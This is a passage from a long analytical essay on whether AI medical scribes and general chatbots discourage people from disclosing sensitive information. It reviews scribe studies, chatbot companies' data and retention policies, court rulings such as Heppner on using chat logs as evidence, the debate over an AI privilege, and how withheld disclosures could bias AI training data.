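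The fall in "symptoms" is therefore weak evidence about patients' candour. Almost all the GPs said that the scribe summarised the physical examination badly. Van Linschoten and colleagues attribute this to GPs not describing their findings aloud in enough detail. If a GP reads a thermometer silently, for example, the software cannot record the temperature. The GPs could add results by hand, but they may have done so less carefully when the software had already written the rest of the note.

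Drinking or drug use would probably count as "context", which covered risk behaviour, self-care and family history. The number of these details in the notes hardly changed (ratio 1.03, 0.89 to 1.18). But that number depends both on what patients say and on how much of it reaches the note. If a GP working alone wrote down 75% of what patients mentioned and the scribe captured 90%, patients could mention 14% less with the scribe and the ratio would still be 1.03.

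Some of the Toronto doctors interviewed by Huang and colleagues described scribe notes that differed greatly from what the patient had disclosed. One had discussed weight loss and nutrition with a woman who had metastatic cancer, but the note didn't mention the cancer because both of them already knew about it. Another patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis.

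### More symptoms but fewer diagnoses in Boston

In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in and around Boston. The notes came from four matched groups of equal size: visits with an AI scribe, visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits from the year before AI scribes arrived. GPT-4o, a language model, scored each note from 0 to 10 on six kinds of psychiatric and neurological symptoms.

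The AI-scribed notes scored highest on all six. For negative emotions such as fear and sadness, the average was 2.05 with an AI scribe, 1.79 with a human scribe and 1.57 without a scribe in the same period. But doctors diagnosed depression, prescribed an antidepressant or made a psychiatric referral at 14% of AI-scribed visits, compared with 17% of unscribed ones. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds were 17% lower with an AI scribe (odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). Visits with a human scribe showed no clear difference.

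The higher symptom scores are not good evidence that patients spoke more freely. AI-scribed notes were 72% longer than unscribed notes, so they had more room for symptoms. Scores also rose most for problems with movement and sensation, which patients usually have little reason to hide. They rose 51% for those problems and 31% for negative emotions, which looks more like thorough note-taking than greater candour. But length can't fully explain the higher scores, because human scribes wrote even longer notes that scored lower. Another language model's phrasing may also have affected GPT-4o's scores.

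Castro and colleagues suggest that the rate of diagnosis and treatment may be lower because automation makes doctors less active, as autopilot may weaken pilots' skills. A chilling effect could also explain it, if patients told a doctor with a scribe about poor sleep and tiredness but denied feeling hopeless. The notes would then list many symptoms, but the doctor would have less reason to diagnose depression.

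However, doctors' treatment decisions hardly differed. They made 151 psychiatric referrals with an AI scribe and 150 without one in the same period. They prescribed antidepressants at 275 visits with a scribe and 317 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap came from diagnosis codes, which doctors entered for depression at 447 visits with a scribe and 604 without. Some doctors may have entered fewer codes when the software had already described the patient's mood in the note.

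The patients also differed in their recent history of depression, although Castro and colleagues matched the groups on earlier depression diagnoses. In the AI group, 17% had a depression diagnosis from the previous two years, compared with 20% of the unscribed group. Such a diagnosis multiplied the odds of a new diagnosis, prescription or referral by about 21. A rough calculation suggests that this imbalance explains nearly half of the raw gap of 147 visits. The adjusted odds ratio accounts for the imbalance and leaves a gap of about 80 visits in 5,000.

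On the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form, 5% of patients in each group scored 10 or more, a common threshold for moderate depression. This makes it less likely that the AI group was much less depressed at the time, though patients may have underreported symptoms on a form that went into their records. Castro and colleagues did not report whether the notes of patients with high scores mentioned depression less often when a scribe was present. That comparison would have been closer to a test of disclosure, because it starts with people who had already reported symptoms.

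### Patients who refuse and doctors who choose

Castro and colleagues identified AI-scribed visits by looking for a statement of patient consent in the note. Patients who refused are therefore missing from the AI group and may be in the unscribed group. If people with depression refuse more often, this alone would lower the AI group's rate of diagnosis and treatment and could raise the unscribed group's.

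Whether this matters depends on how many patients refused, which Castro and colleagues did not report. If 10% refused, and 40% of them would have received a diagnosis, prescription or referral compared with 17% of all patients, the rate among those who accepted would be 14.4%. That would explain nearly all of the raw gap even if no one had said less. If only 0.5% refused, as at Kaiser Permanente, refusals would explain almost none of it. The Dutch study also excluded consultations in which people declined to take part.

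Doctors, too, influence which visits have a scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, by Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), examined 10,344 visits to a Stanford emergency department where doctors chose whether to use a scribe at each visit, and used one at 18% of them. Patients at the visits with a scribe were younger and less seriously ill, and 30% of them saw the doctor by video, compared with 10% of the others. The study did not measure disclosure, but it shows how much visits with and without a scribe can differ before the conversation starts. According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), British GPs who used scribes did so in an average of 60% of their consultations.

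Some doctors in Toronto left the scribe off for the most sensitive conversations. If doctors do this, scribed visits will contain fewer disclosures even if recording discourages nobody. Huang and colleagues could not directly observe how patients spoke with the scribe off, because they left the room when a patient refused to have observers or the doctor decided not to use the scribe.

### A more attentive doctor

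Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors thought the scribe helped them listen. One said that patients with mental health problems felt more heard, because they had sometimes taken typing as a sign that the doctor wasn't paying attention. Another had more time for small talk. If these impressions are right, the extra attention could make up for some of the disclosure that recording deters.

*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from eight psychiatrists and four actors in Dubai. The actors played patients with conditions such as depression and schizophrenia, and each psychiatrist held consultations with and without a scribe. One actor, who picked at her dress as part of her role, said that psychiatrists with a scribe noticed immediately, while those who were typing noticed only after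 she had picked at it much more. One psychiatrist said the scribe had left time to ask about past trauma. Patients who would never bring up abuse themselves might mention it if the doctor asked.

However, the psychiatrists always used the scribe second, so they may have asked more because they had already practised. One psychiatrist noticed no difference in empathy. The actors had no secrets of their own at stake, so their comfort is poor evidence of how real patients would feel about having their account of abuse recorded. The actor who played a patient with schizophrenia thought such a patient might refuse the scribe. Only two of the eight psychiatrists said they had asked permission to record.

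### How a cautious claim became a firm one

In September 2026 Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell published a review in BMJ Digital Health & AI of research on AI scribes. STV News' *AI scribes failing to capture 'vital information' when generating medical notes* quotes their suggestion that patients may "adapt their behaviour" and that a "lack of trust may lead to less disclosure". The announcement from the reviewers' university, the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences*, lists the suggestion among the findings but says only that patients "may be hesitant" to reveal drug use, domestic abuse or mental health problems. A summary for clinicians, epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), opens by stating the effect as fact: "An AI scribe changes what patients tell you."

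The underlying evidence does not support that version. According to Medical Economics, the reviewers found 27 articles, 13 of them empirical, and acknowledged that their analysis of risks relies largely on editorials and opinion pieces. They searched for articles on 20 March 2026. The most relevant empirical studies published by then include the survey by Lawrence and colleagues, which asked patients what they expected to withhold, and the Dutch study, in which most patients said they felt no barrier. Neither study found that patients actually said less when the doctor used a scribe.

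The summary recommends offering to turn the scribe off for sensitive subjects. That advice may still be sensible, because it takes little effort to follow and could help uneasy patients. But a doctor who reads only the opening line could think that researchers have already measured the effect.

### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether recording makes patients say less, researchers would need to randomly choose which visits a scribe records. Castro and colleagues worry that scribes are spreading too fast for such trials. But Medical Economics mentions a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which fewer than 10% of patients declined a scribe, so random assignment is possible in at least some places.

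Comparing visits that use an AI scribe with visits where the doctor types would measure the combined effect of the recording and the doctor's greater attention. To separate the two, a third group of patients could see a doctor who takes no notes during the visit and dictates them afterwards. This doctor would be about as free to listen as one with a scribe, so any difference between the third group and the scribe group would mainly reflect the recording. Each doctor should see patients from all three groups, because some doctors hear more disclosures than others whatever technology they use.

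Before each visit, staff would need to tell the patient whether software would record it and, if so, who could access the audio and how long the clinic would keep it. Afterwards, researchers would check whether patients had understood. Otherwise, a finding of no difference would be as ambiguous as the Dutch result.

The researchers could measure disclosure by giving every patient a short paper form to put in a sealed box after the visit, since they could not rely on notes or transcripts. The form would ask whether the patient had recently used illegal drugs, been hurt by a partner or thought about suicide, and whether they had told the doctor that day. Its colour would show the patient's group, but nothing on it would identify the patient. About the same share of each group should report each problem, so if a smaller share of the recorded group said they had told the doctor, that would be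 evidence of withholding. If a smaller share of that group reported a problem at all, the scribe might have made them wary of the form too.

If the form were anonymous, nobody could follow up with a patient who reported suicidal thoughts only there, so the clinic would have to give everyone information about where to find help.

The analysis should keep patients who refuse the scribe in the group they were randomly assigned to. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are living with abuse. In the group without a scribe, 50 of those 100 tell the doctor. In the scribe group, 100 patients refuse the recording. Of these, 30 are living with abuse, and 15 of those 30 tell the doctor. Of the 70 abused patients who accept the scribe, 30 tell the doctor.

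Of the 1,000 patients offered a scribe, 45 (4.5%) disclosed abuse, compared with 5% in the group without a scribe, so offering it reduced disclosure by a tenth. Counting only recorded visits, where 30 of 900 patients (3.3%) disclosed abuse, would make the drop look like a third. It could also understate the drop, if patients who refused the scribe became suspicious and told the doctor nothing. Researchers should therefore give the anonymous form to patients who refuse, and count those who cancel after learning about the scribe.

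Such a trial would have to be very large in primary care, because few patients have something sensitive to disclose at any one visit. It could be much smaller where such disclosures are common, such as in an addiction clinic. If 40% of patients disclosed recent drug use without recording and 32% did so with it, about 560 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But patients at an addiction clinic usually come to talk about drugs, and recording might have more effect on someone who comes about a sore throat and is still deciding whether to mention drug use.

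## Who can read chatbot conversations, and the dispute over legal confidentiality

A doctor who uses an AI scribe still has a professional duty to keep the patient's words private, but the company behind a general-purpose chatbot usually does not. What happens to a chatbot conversation depends mostly on the company's rules and on whether the police or an opponent in a lawsuit seeks it. Companies usually train on users' conversations unless the users have opted out. Conversations seldom end up in court, but some users have been surprised to find theirs there.

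### What the companies allow themselves to do

Stanford researchers read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies trained on users' chats by default, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), and some gave users no way to opt out. Some kept chats indefinitely, and some let people read them for training. Anthropic had made training the default in September 2025, a month before the article appeared.

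*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as of February 2026. All five companies trained on consumer chats by default, and all reserved the right to have people read them. Only Gemini's interface warned users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, worked from policies, help pages and settings, so his comparison shows what the companies may do but not how often anyone reads a chat.

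Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so human reviewers can read only a tiny share of conversations. OpenAI's software scans chats for signs of danger and passes some to reviewers, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (2026). An account of violence is therefore presumably much more likely to reach a person than a request for a recipe.

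Users who opt out of training can still have their conversations used for it. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis's summary of his study, reports that at least two of the companies override the opt-out for a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Someone who marks down a bad answer about an overdose could make everything they had typed before it available for training. Google's users generally lose their saved chats if they turn off the setting that allows broader reuse. At Anthropic, agreeing to training extends storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the conversation. If a reviewer has read a chat, Google can keep it for up to three years after the user deletes it.

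Advertising is a newer use. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements with American adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. It personalises them by default, drawing on past chats if the memory feature is on. All five companies promise not to sell users' data, but a company could keep that promise and still use conversations to choose which advertisements to show.

### Deleted chats and the New York Times lawsuit

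A court can also prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete a chat. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and in 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). The order suspended this for free and ordinary paid accounts, but not for Enterprise and Edu plans. It also did not affect business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their prompts, because there was nothing to preserve.

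The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats as of 26 September. The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside. In October it said only a small legal and security team could open this data, which dated from April to September 2025.

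The newspaper also wanted to read some of the chats, partly to look for users who had tried to get around its paywall. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. It later demanded 20 million, and a judge upheld the orders to produce them on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI first ran a process to remove or mask personal information, and restricted what the newspaper could copy. In March a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over tens of millions of logs, according to Schliep's *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL* (2026).

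OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs. If the total was 20 billion and the sample of 20 million was random, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 conversations had about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of having at least one in the sample. The chance that anyone recognised the person was far smaller, because the lawyers were looking for evidence about newspaper articles in files without names. But a reader could still recognise the people in a detailed story about a custody dispute in a small town.

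Some chats have become public by accident. Several chatbots let users publish a conversation at a web link, and in 2025 Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations shared this way by people who may have expected only a friend to open the link. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You? Part 2*, Christakis (2026) lists past incidents involving leaks through sharing features, open databases and exposed login details.

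### Chats as evidence

Waldvogel and De Vynck, reporters at *The Washington Post*, searched public records and local news in 2026 and found 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is probably higher, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect. In many of these cases, the logs came from users' own devices, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

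In Missouri, a student named Ryan Schaefer let the police search his phone after somebody damaged 17 cars. On the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT whether there was "any way they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty. In another case, a teenager known in court as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. He had not confessed to anything, but the companies' lawyers put his chats into the court record, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark.

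Governments obtain far fewer chats from OpenAI itself, though the number is rising. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly one account for every ten million users. The risk is much higher for people the police already suspect, who also have the most reason to hold back.

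Investigators can also start with a prompt and ask the chatbot company who typed it. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre, describes what may be the first warrant to OpenAI for a user's prompts. Investigators knew two prompts that someone had typed into ChatGPT and asked for that person's name, address and other conversations. In a broader version, which Christakis calls a reverse-prompt warrant, police would ask for everyone who had entered a given prompt. This could make far more people hold back, because anyone who had asked how to get abortion pills, for example, might appear on a list without being suspected of a crime.

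EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the government should need a warrant to see chat logs, as it does for private emails. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that the main US law on communications privacy covers chatbots, since courts have long treated what people type into websites as electronic communications. But stronger rules on government requests to companies would not have helped Schaefer. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the *Post* that most people consent when police ask to search their phones.

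### The *Heppner* ruling

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. On his own initiative, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to work out what he might argue in his defence, and he later shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. Rakoff knew of no earlier US case on the question.

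American law protects communications between client and lawyer if they are confidential and their purpose is legal advice. Rakoff found that at least two of these three elements were missing. Claude isn't a lawyer, and the chats weren't confidential, because users had agreed to a privacy policy that let Anthropic collect what they typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff thought the purpose of the chats was harder to decide. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. But they hadn't, and when prosecutors asked Claude for legal advice, its answer was that it couldn't formally give any.

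Heppner also relied on the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff replied that the rule exists to protect lawyers' thinking and these documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner created them. A jury convicted Heppner in May.

The finding on confidentiality is the most likely to affect other users. Rakoff did not ask whether anyone at Anthropic had read the chats, because the policy allowed disclosure either way. He cited the February 2025 version, written seven months before Anthropic made training on users' chats the default. He added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him in confidence, Heppner had given up the privilege for that too. Another judge might apply this reasoning to a patient who pastes therapy notes into a chatbot, though the case did not raise that question.

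### Rulings that went the other way

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a Michigan magistrate judge refused to make Sohyon Warner hand over ChatGPT logs. Warner was suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to help draft documents, according to NAAG's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026). *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rulings from Colorado, Texas and New York. The Texas judge held that people lose work-product protection only if they show the material to an opponent or make it much easier for an opponent to get, and that typing it into ChatGPT did neither. Texas law also explicitly protects material prepared by the party, not only by the lawyer.

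In the New York case, *Assini v Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the chats that John Recchio, who was representing himself, had used to draft his court filings, and for any chats that mentioned the plaintiffs, their company or the case. Fischer (2026) cancelled the subpoena. She adopted the Colorado judge's view that people can reasonably expect "some privacy and confidentiality" from a chatbot, even if they know a company stores their words.

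Lee and colleagues think different facts explain most of the disagreement with *Heppner*. Heppner was a criminal defendant who acted apart from his lawyers, while Warner and Recchio had no lawyers. But these differences don't explain the disagreement about confidentiality. The Colorado judge accepted that companies collect chats for training and still thought users could expect some privacy, whereas Rakoff treated the same practice as a reason they could not.

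The split between the courts hardly matters for most sensitive disclosures, because the people who won had used a chatbot to prepare for a lawsuit. None of these rulings gives work-product protection to someone who tells a chatbot about a drug habit or a violent partner when no lawsuit is in view. Even in the Texas case, the judge ordered the party to hand over pages that were not genuine preparation.

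### When a company contacts the police

A company may also report a user without being asked. American law lets providers disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require them to, whereas *Tarasoff* gave Californian therapists a duty to protect potential victims. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it reports users when a human reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Starting in March, a user in Florida named Darren Zhou repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which in May alerted local police, who found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty to charges based on both sets of messages and received eight years' probation. In another case, OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Brazil who had said he wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and Brazilian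 authorities arrested him.

By contrast, before the mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI banned the suspect's account for breaking its rules but decided not to tell the Canadian authorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised. After shootings in Canada and Florida and the suicides of some heavy users, the company said it would be more proactive about reporting. But it won't say how many users it reports, and the April wording still requires imminent danger, so outsiders can't tell how much its practice has changed.

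An invented example shows why the threshold is hard to set. Suppose 800 of 800 million users are planning violence. If a company reports 90% of them, and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of everyone else, the police receive 720 correct reports and about 8,000 mistaken ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the mistakes but miss more people who are planning an attack. Some of the people reported by mistake might have described violent thoughts to get help not acting on them. Justice Clark feared that a duty to warn would keep people like this out of therapy. Christakis notes that the companies' criteria and error rates are almost entirely secret, so users can't judge the risk of being reported.

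### A privilege for chatbot conversations

In 2025 Altman proposed giving conversations with AI the same legal protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. The main argument for this is candour, as it was in *Jaffee*. Another is fairness, since a privilege that covers only therapy leaves out people who turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist. OpenAI had its own interest in the proposal, as it was fighting demands for its logs that year.

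Robbins, a law professor at American University, makes the opposing case in *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*. Robbins argues that existing privileges protect a relationship with a person who has an enforceable duty of secrecy, such as a therapist who could lose a licence. A chatbot has no licence, and its provider can rewrite the terms of service. He also expects people to abuse an AI privilege. Litigants could pass damaging material through a chatbot and then call it privileged, and companies could advertise a "confidential therapist" while shielding their systems from regulators.

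Legislators could avoid some of these problems. They could give a chatbot privilege to the user, just as the therapy privilege belongs to the patient, so that a company couldn't invoke it against a regulator. The same law could require the company to keep conversations confidential. Any privilege would presumably also need an exception for serious threats, like the one the justices left room for in *Jaffee*.

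The loss of evidence is harder to avoid. Justice Stevens answered this concern in *Jaffee* by saying that patients wouldn't make damaging admissions without a privilege. His answer is less convincing for chatbots, because Schaefer asked his questions without any privilege and some users wrongly believe that health privacy law protects them.

The case for a privilege becomes stronger as more users learn that they don't have one. Suppose that 100 people would admit a crime to a chatbot if a privilege existed, and that 90 of them would do so without one because they don't know the law. With a privilege, courts would lose up to 90 admissions as evidence, and ten more people would speak candidly. If publicity about cases like *Heppner* taught people the risk, and only 40 would still make the admission without a privilege, then creating one would lose the courts up to 40 admissions and lead 60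 more people to speak candidly.

Robbins argues that any gain in candour is speculative, since people already tell chatbots sensitive things. He is right that nobody has measured this gain. But people who disclose some things may still withhold others, as Kwesi and colleagues' interviews with users illustrate.

Even a privilege as strong as therapy's might not have helped R.K.C., because many American courts set that privilege aside when people sue over their own mental health. No statute defined a chatbot privilege when Robbins wrote in November 2025. In August 2026 Laura Abelson, an evidence expert at Southern Methodist University, told the *Post* that chatbot conversations still had no privilege and that courts were very unlikely to create one themselves.

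### Narrower remedies

Robbins would rather have legislatures limit what companies may keep and how they may use it, and have judges decide case by case what to disclose, for example by reading the chats privately first. Christakis favours technical barriers as well.

| Remedy | Legal demand to the company | Reading by staff | Training and advertising | Search of the user's phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
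| Privilege | Keeps most chats out of evidence | No effect | No effect | Keeps most chats out of evidence |
| Short retention | Helps only after deletion | Leaves less time for it | Little effect if reuse comes first | No effect if the phone still shows the chat |
| Ban on secondary use | No effect | Stops reading for training | Stops both | No effect |
| Processing the company can't read | Leaves little to hand over | Stops it | Stops both | No effect |

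The New York Times case shows the weakness of short retention periods, because a judge can suspend deletion. Not storing chats protects users better, as it did for OpenAI's business customers whose contracts ruled out storage. But a chatbot that stores nothing can't remember a user's earlier conversations, and some people who confide in chatbots value that memory.

Few of the British users whom Malki and colleagues surveyed worried about their conversations being used to train AI, so banning only that use might do little to make people more candid. A ban that also covered advertising would probably reassure more people.

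Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the company, which then decrypts it to produce a reply. Newer systems process the message inside hardware designed so that the company can't see the contents. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode of this kind for conversations with its chatbot. Christakis calls it the first mass-market example of confidentiality that depends on design rather than a promise. He also acknowledges a drawback, which is that a company can't report someone like Zhou if it can't read the conversation.

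Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. It would combine this kind of technical protection with fast deletion, very limited human access and a ban on using the conversations for training or advertising. He argues that companies should accept these limits before asking for a privilege, because it is hard to justify denying courts access to conversations that the company itself reuses. Rakoff's ruling supports his argument, since Anthropic's policy helped defeat Heppner's claim.

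However, a separate mode for sensitive subjects might remind people that their other chats are less private, much as elaborate assurances of confidentiality can make survey respondents wary.

### Whether people changed what they typed

Nobody seems to have measured whether people told chatbots less after the preservation order, *Heppner* or the reports of chats in court. EFF predicts that a lack of privacy protections would deter people from using AI to seek help, but offers no measurements. American lawyers have been telling clients not to treat chatbots as confidants, and their warnings became more urgent after *Heppner*, according to Reuters' *Your Chats Can Be Used Against You Warn AI Lawyers* (2026). But few people who confide in a chatbot about abuse or depression will have a lawyer to warn them.

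OpenAI now reports more than a billion weekly users, up from about 800 million in 2025. Like Justice Scalia's point about therapy, this growth shows that fear hasn't driven most users away, but it doesn't show whether they disclose less.

Researchers could use the preservation order to test for a chilling effect, because it covered ordinary accounts but not the Edu accounts that universities provide. They could compare how often each group raised subjects such as drug use or abuse before and after news of the order spread. A fall among ordinary users alone would suggest that the order made people disclose less. However, many people never heard about the order, and students with Edu accounts may already have been more guarded because their university controls how long their chats are kept. The comparison would also require OpenAI's cooperation and someone to sort private conversations by topic.

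## What withholding does to AI trained on disclosures

When people tell a chatbot or a doctor less, they change the data that companies use to train later AI models. Some people opt out of training or never open an account, so none of their conversations reach the data. Others keep talking but change what they say, leaving out details such as drug use or a violent partner. A company can count the people who opt out, but it can't see what the others left out.

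If people mainly withhold conversations about abuse, the remaining data will make abuse look rarer than it is. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, which means that whether something is missing depends on its content. If a fault deleted every tenth conversation instead, the rest would still be a fair sample.

### How far the share of a topic can shift

Let *s* be the share of conversations that would concern a sensitive topic if nobody held back. Let *k*₁ be the fraction of those conversations that reach the training data, and *k*₀ the fraction of all other conversations that do. The topic's share of the data is then

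*s*′ = *s*·*k*₁ / (*s*·*k*₁ + (1 − *s*)·*k*₀)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations are sensitive (*s* = 10%), and that the company receives 60% of these and 90% of the others. Its data then contain 60 sensitive conversations and 810 others, so the sensitive share falls to 6.9%. If the people behind the 40 missing sensitive conversations had stayed and talked about something else, the data would contain 850 other conversations, and the sensitive share would be 6.6%.

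Opting out has probably caused little bias in training data so far. Companies usually train on chats by default, and only 15 of the 211 British users surveyed by Malki and colleagues had opted out. Even if people withheld 20% of sensitive conversations and 6% of others, the sensitive share of the training data would fall only from, say, 10% to 8.6%. Self-censorship could cause more bias, but nobody knows how common it is.

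A company that knew *k*₁ and *k*₀ could correct the share by reweighting. In the first example, it would count each sensitive conversation 1.5 times (0.9 ÷ 0.6), so that 60 counted as 90, which is 10% of the new total of 900. But the company can't calculate *k*₁ from the conversations alone, so it would need an outside estimate, for instance from an anonymous survey.

Reweighting also can't restore kinds of cases that are missing entirely. Suppose 80 of the 100 sensitive conversations are about past abuse, and 20 come from people whose abuser still reads their phone. If all 60 that reach the training data are about past abuse, reweighting brings the topic back to 10% but gives the model no examples of the more dangerous situation.

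### Bargaining games

The clearest experiments on how people behave when they know they are training an AI involve money rather than personal disclosures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer costs that player money. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which some players were told that their choices would train an AI to make such offers. These players rejected more unfair offers than players who hadn't been told, even when they could not benefit from a fairer AI themselves. They continued to do so in a later round, after being told the training was over.

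Each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers did not ask participants why they rejected offers. Kool thought some might not have been considering the AI's future, and that the experiment might have just brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

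*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested whether training an AI changes people's behavior only if they read about the training. Most participants agreed to train an AI, but most chose not to read how it would use their data. Those who read this information rejected more unfair offers, while those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

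This seems to conflict with the 2024 result, where telling people was enough. Perhaps the optional text mattered because it explained that the AI would deal with future participants, which gave readers a reason to teach it fairness. Those who chose to read it may also have already cared more about fairness.

These are bargaining games and do not measure disclosure. Rejecting $1 exposes nobody to shame or arrest, and the players seem to have wanted the AI to learn from them, whereas someone hiding a drug habit wants the opposite. But the 2026 result suggests that a training notice could change what a minority of users contribute without affecting the rest. The company would then have a mix of both kinds of data and might not know which users had read the notice.

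### Photographers whose work trained AI

The evidence is better on whether people contribute less when a company reuses their work. In August 2020 Unsplash, a website where people share photographs for free use, released 25,000 images for purposes that included training commercial AI. Photographers could not opt out and received no payment. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 photographers who had images in the release with 3,754 whose images met the same criteria but were not selected. Unsplash had taken 25,000 search results without specifying an order, so the choice of images was close to arbitrary.

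Photographers in the release uploaded about 1.06 fewer images a month than expected from the comparison group, a 37% drop. The drop was 45% for those with several images in the release and 22% for those with only one. The drop grew after August 2022, when image generators became widely available. Photographers who also used Instagram did not cut their uploads there in the same way, so they had not simply lost interest in photography.

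The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Before the release, the included photographers uploaded 3.44 images a month and the comparison group 1.33. If both groups had halved their uploads for some unrelated reason, the first would have lost 1.72 and the second 0.67. The difference of 1.05 would have counted in the main analysis as an effect of AI training, and it is almost as large as the whole estimate. Peukert and colleagues report broadly similar results from a model that compares percentage changes, but those results were sensitive to the most prolific photographers.

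The researchers also inferred that photographers knew about the release, mainly because Unsplash emails its announcements to users by default. Nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. Money was probably one reason, since the reaction was strongest among people with professional equipment and those advertising for hire, whereas people who confide in a chatbot aren't protecting an income. The study is therefore evidence that reuse can reduce the supply of data, but not that fear of exposure can.

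### People who donated their chats

A study of donated chats suggests that people with more to hide sometimes share more, which would make *k*₁ higher than *k*₀. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. The study offered an extra $20 for sharing chat histories, and 237 people accepted.

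People who said they were more willing to confide in chatbots were also more likely to donate their chats. In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, each one-unit rise in willingness to disclose is associated with about 1.46 times the odds of donating (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.77). People with lower well-being were also more likely to donate. The donated chats included disclosures of suicidal thoughts, childhood trauma and addiction.

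One explanation is that some people are more open with both chatbots and researchers. If the same pattern held for conversations, and people donated 28% of sensitive ones and 20% of the rest, a sensitive topic that made up 10% of all conversations would make up 13.5% of the donated ones.

But donors chose which chats to share and could remove passages first. Someone could donate 50 conversations about loneliness and withhold one about a crime, so a collection can have too many disclosures overall and still lack the ones people most fear sharing. The link between disclosing and donating also rests on how willing people said they were to disclose, because the researchers could measure actual disclosure only in donated chats. And donors gave their chats to university researchers for a stated purpose, which may feel quite different from letting a company train on them.

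Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for differences between donors and other users with a statistical model of who donates. The model included age, gender, relationship status and time on the service, but not willingness to disclose, which predicted donation. Such models can correct for unmeasured differences, but only under strong assumptions.

Many of the chats were also role play. About 31% of sessions included dark or illicit scenarios, and in one a user discussed making and selling methamphetamine. A company that trained on such data could easily mistake role play for real disclosures.

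### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. In 2016 it promised on its website that it would never share conversations for commercial use, adding "Never ever ever". It had removed the promise by July 2017, according to *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024). In January 2018 it licensed conversations, without identifying details, to Loris, a new for-profit company that had the same chief executive and planned to sell customer-service software.

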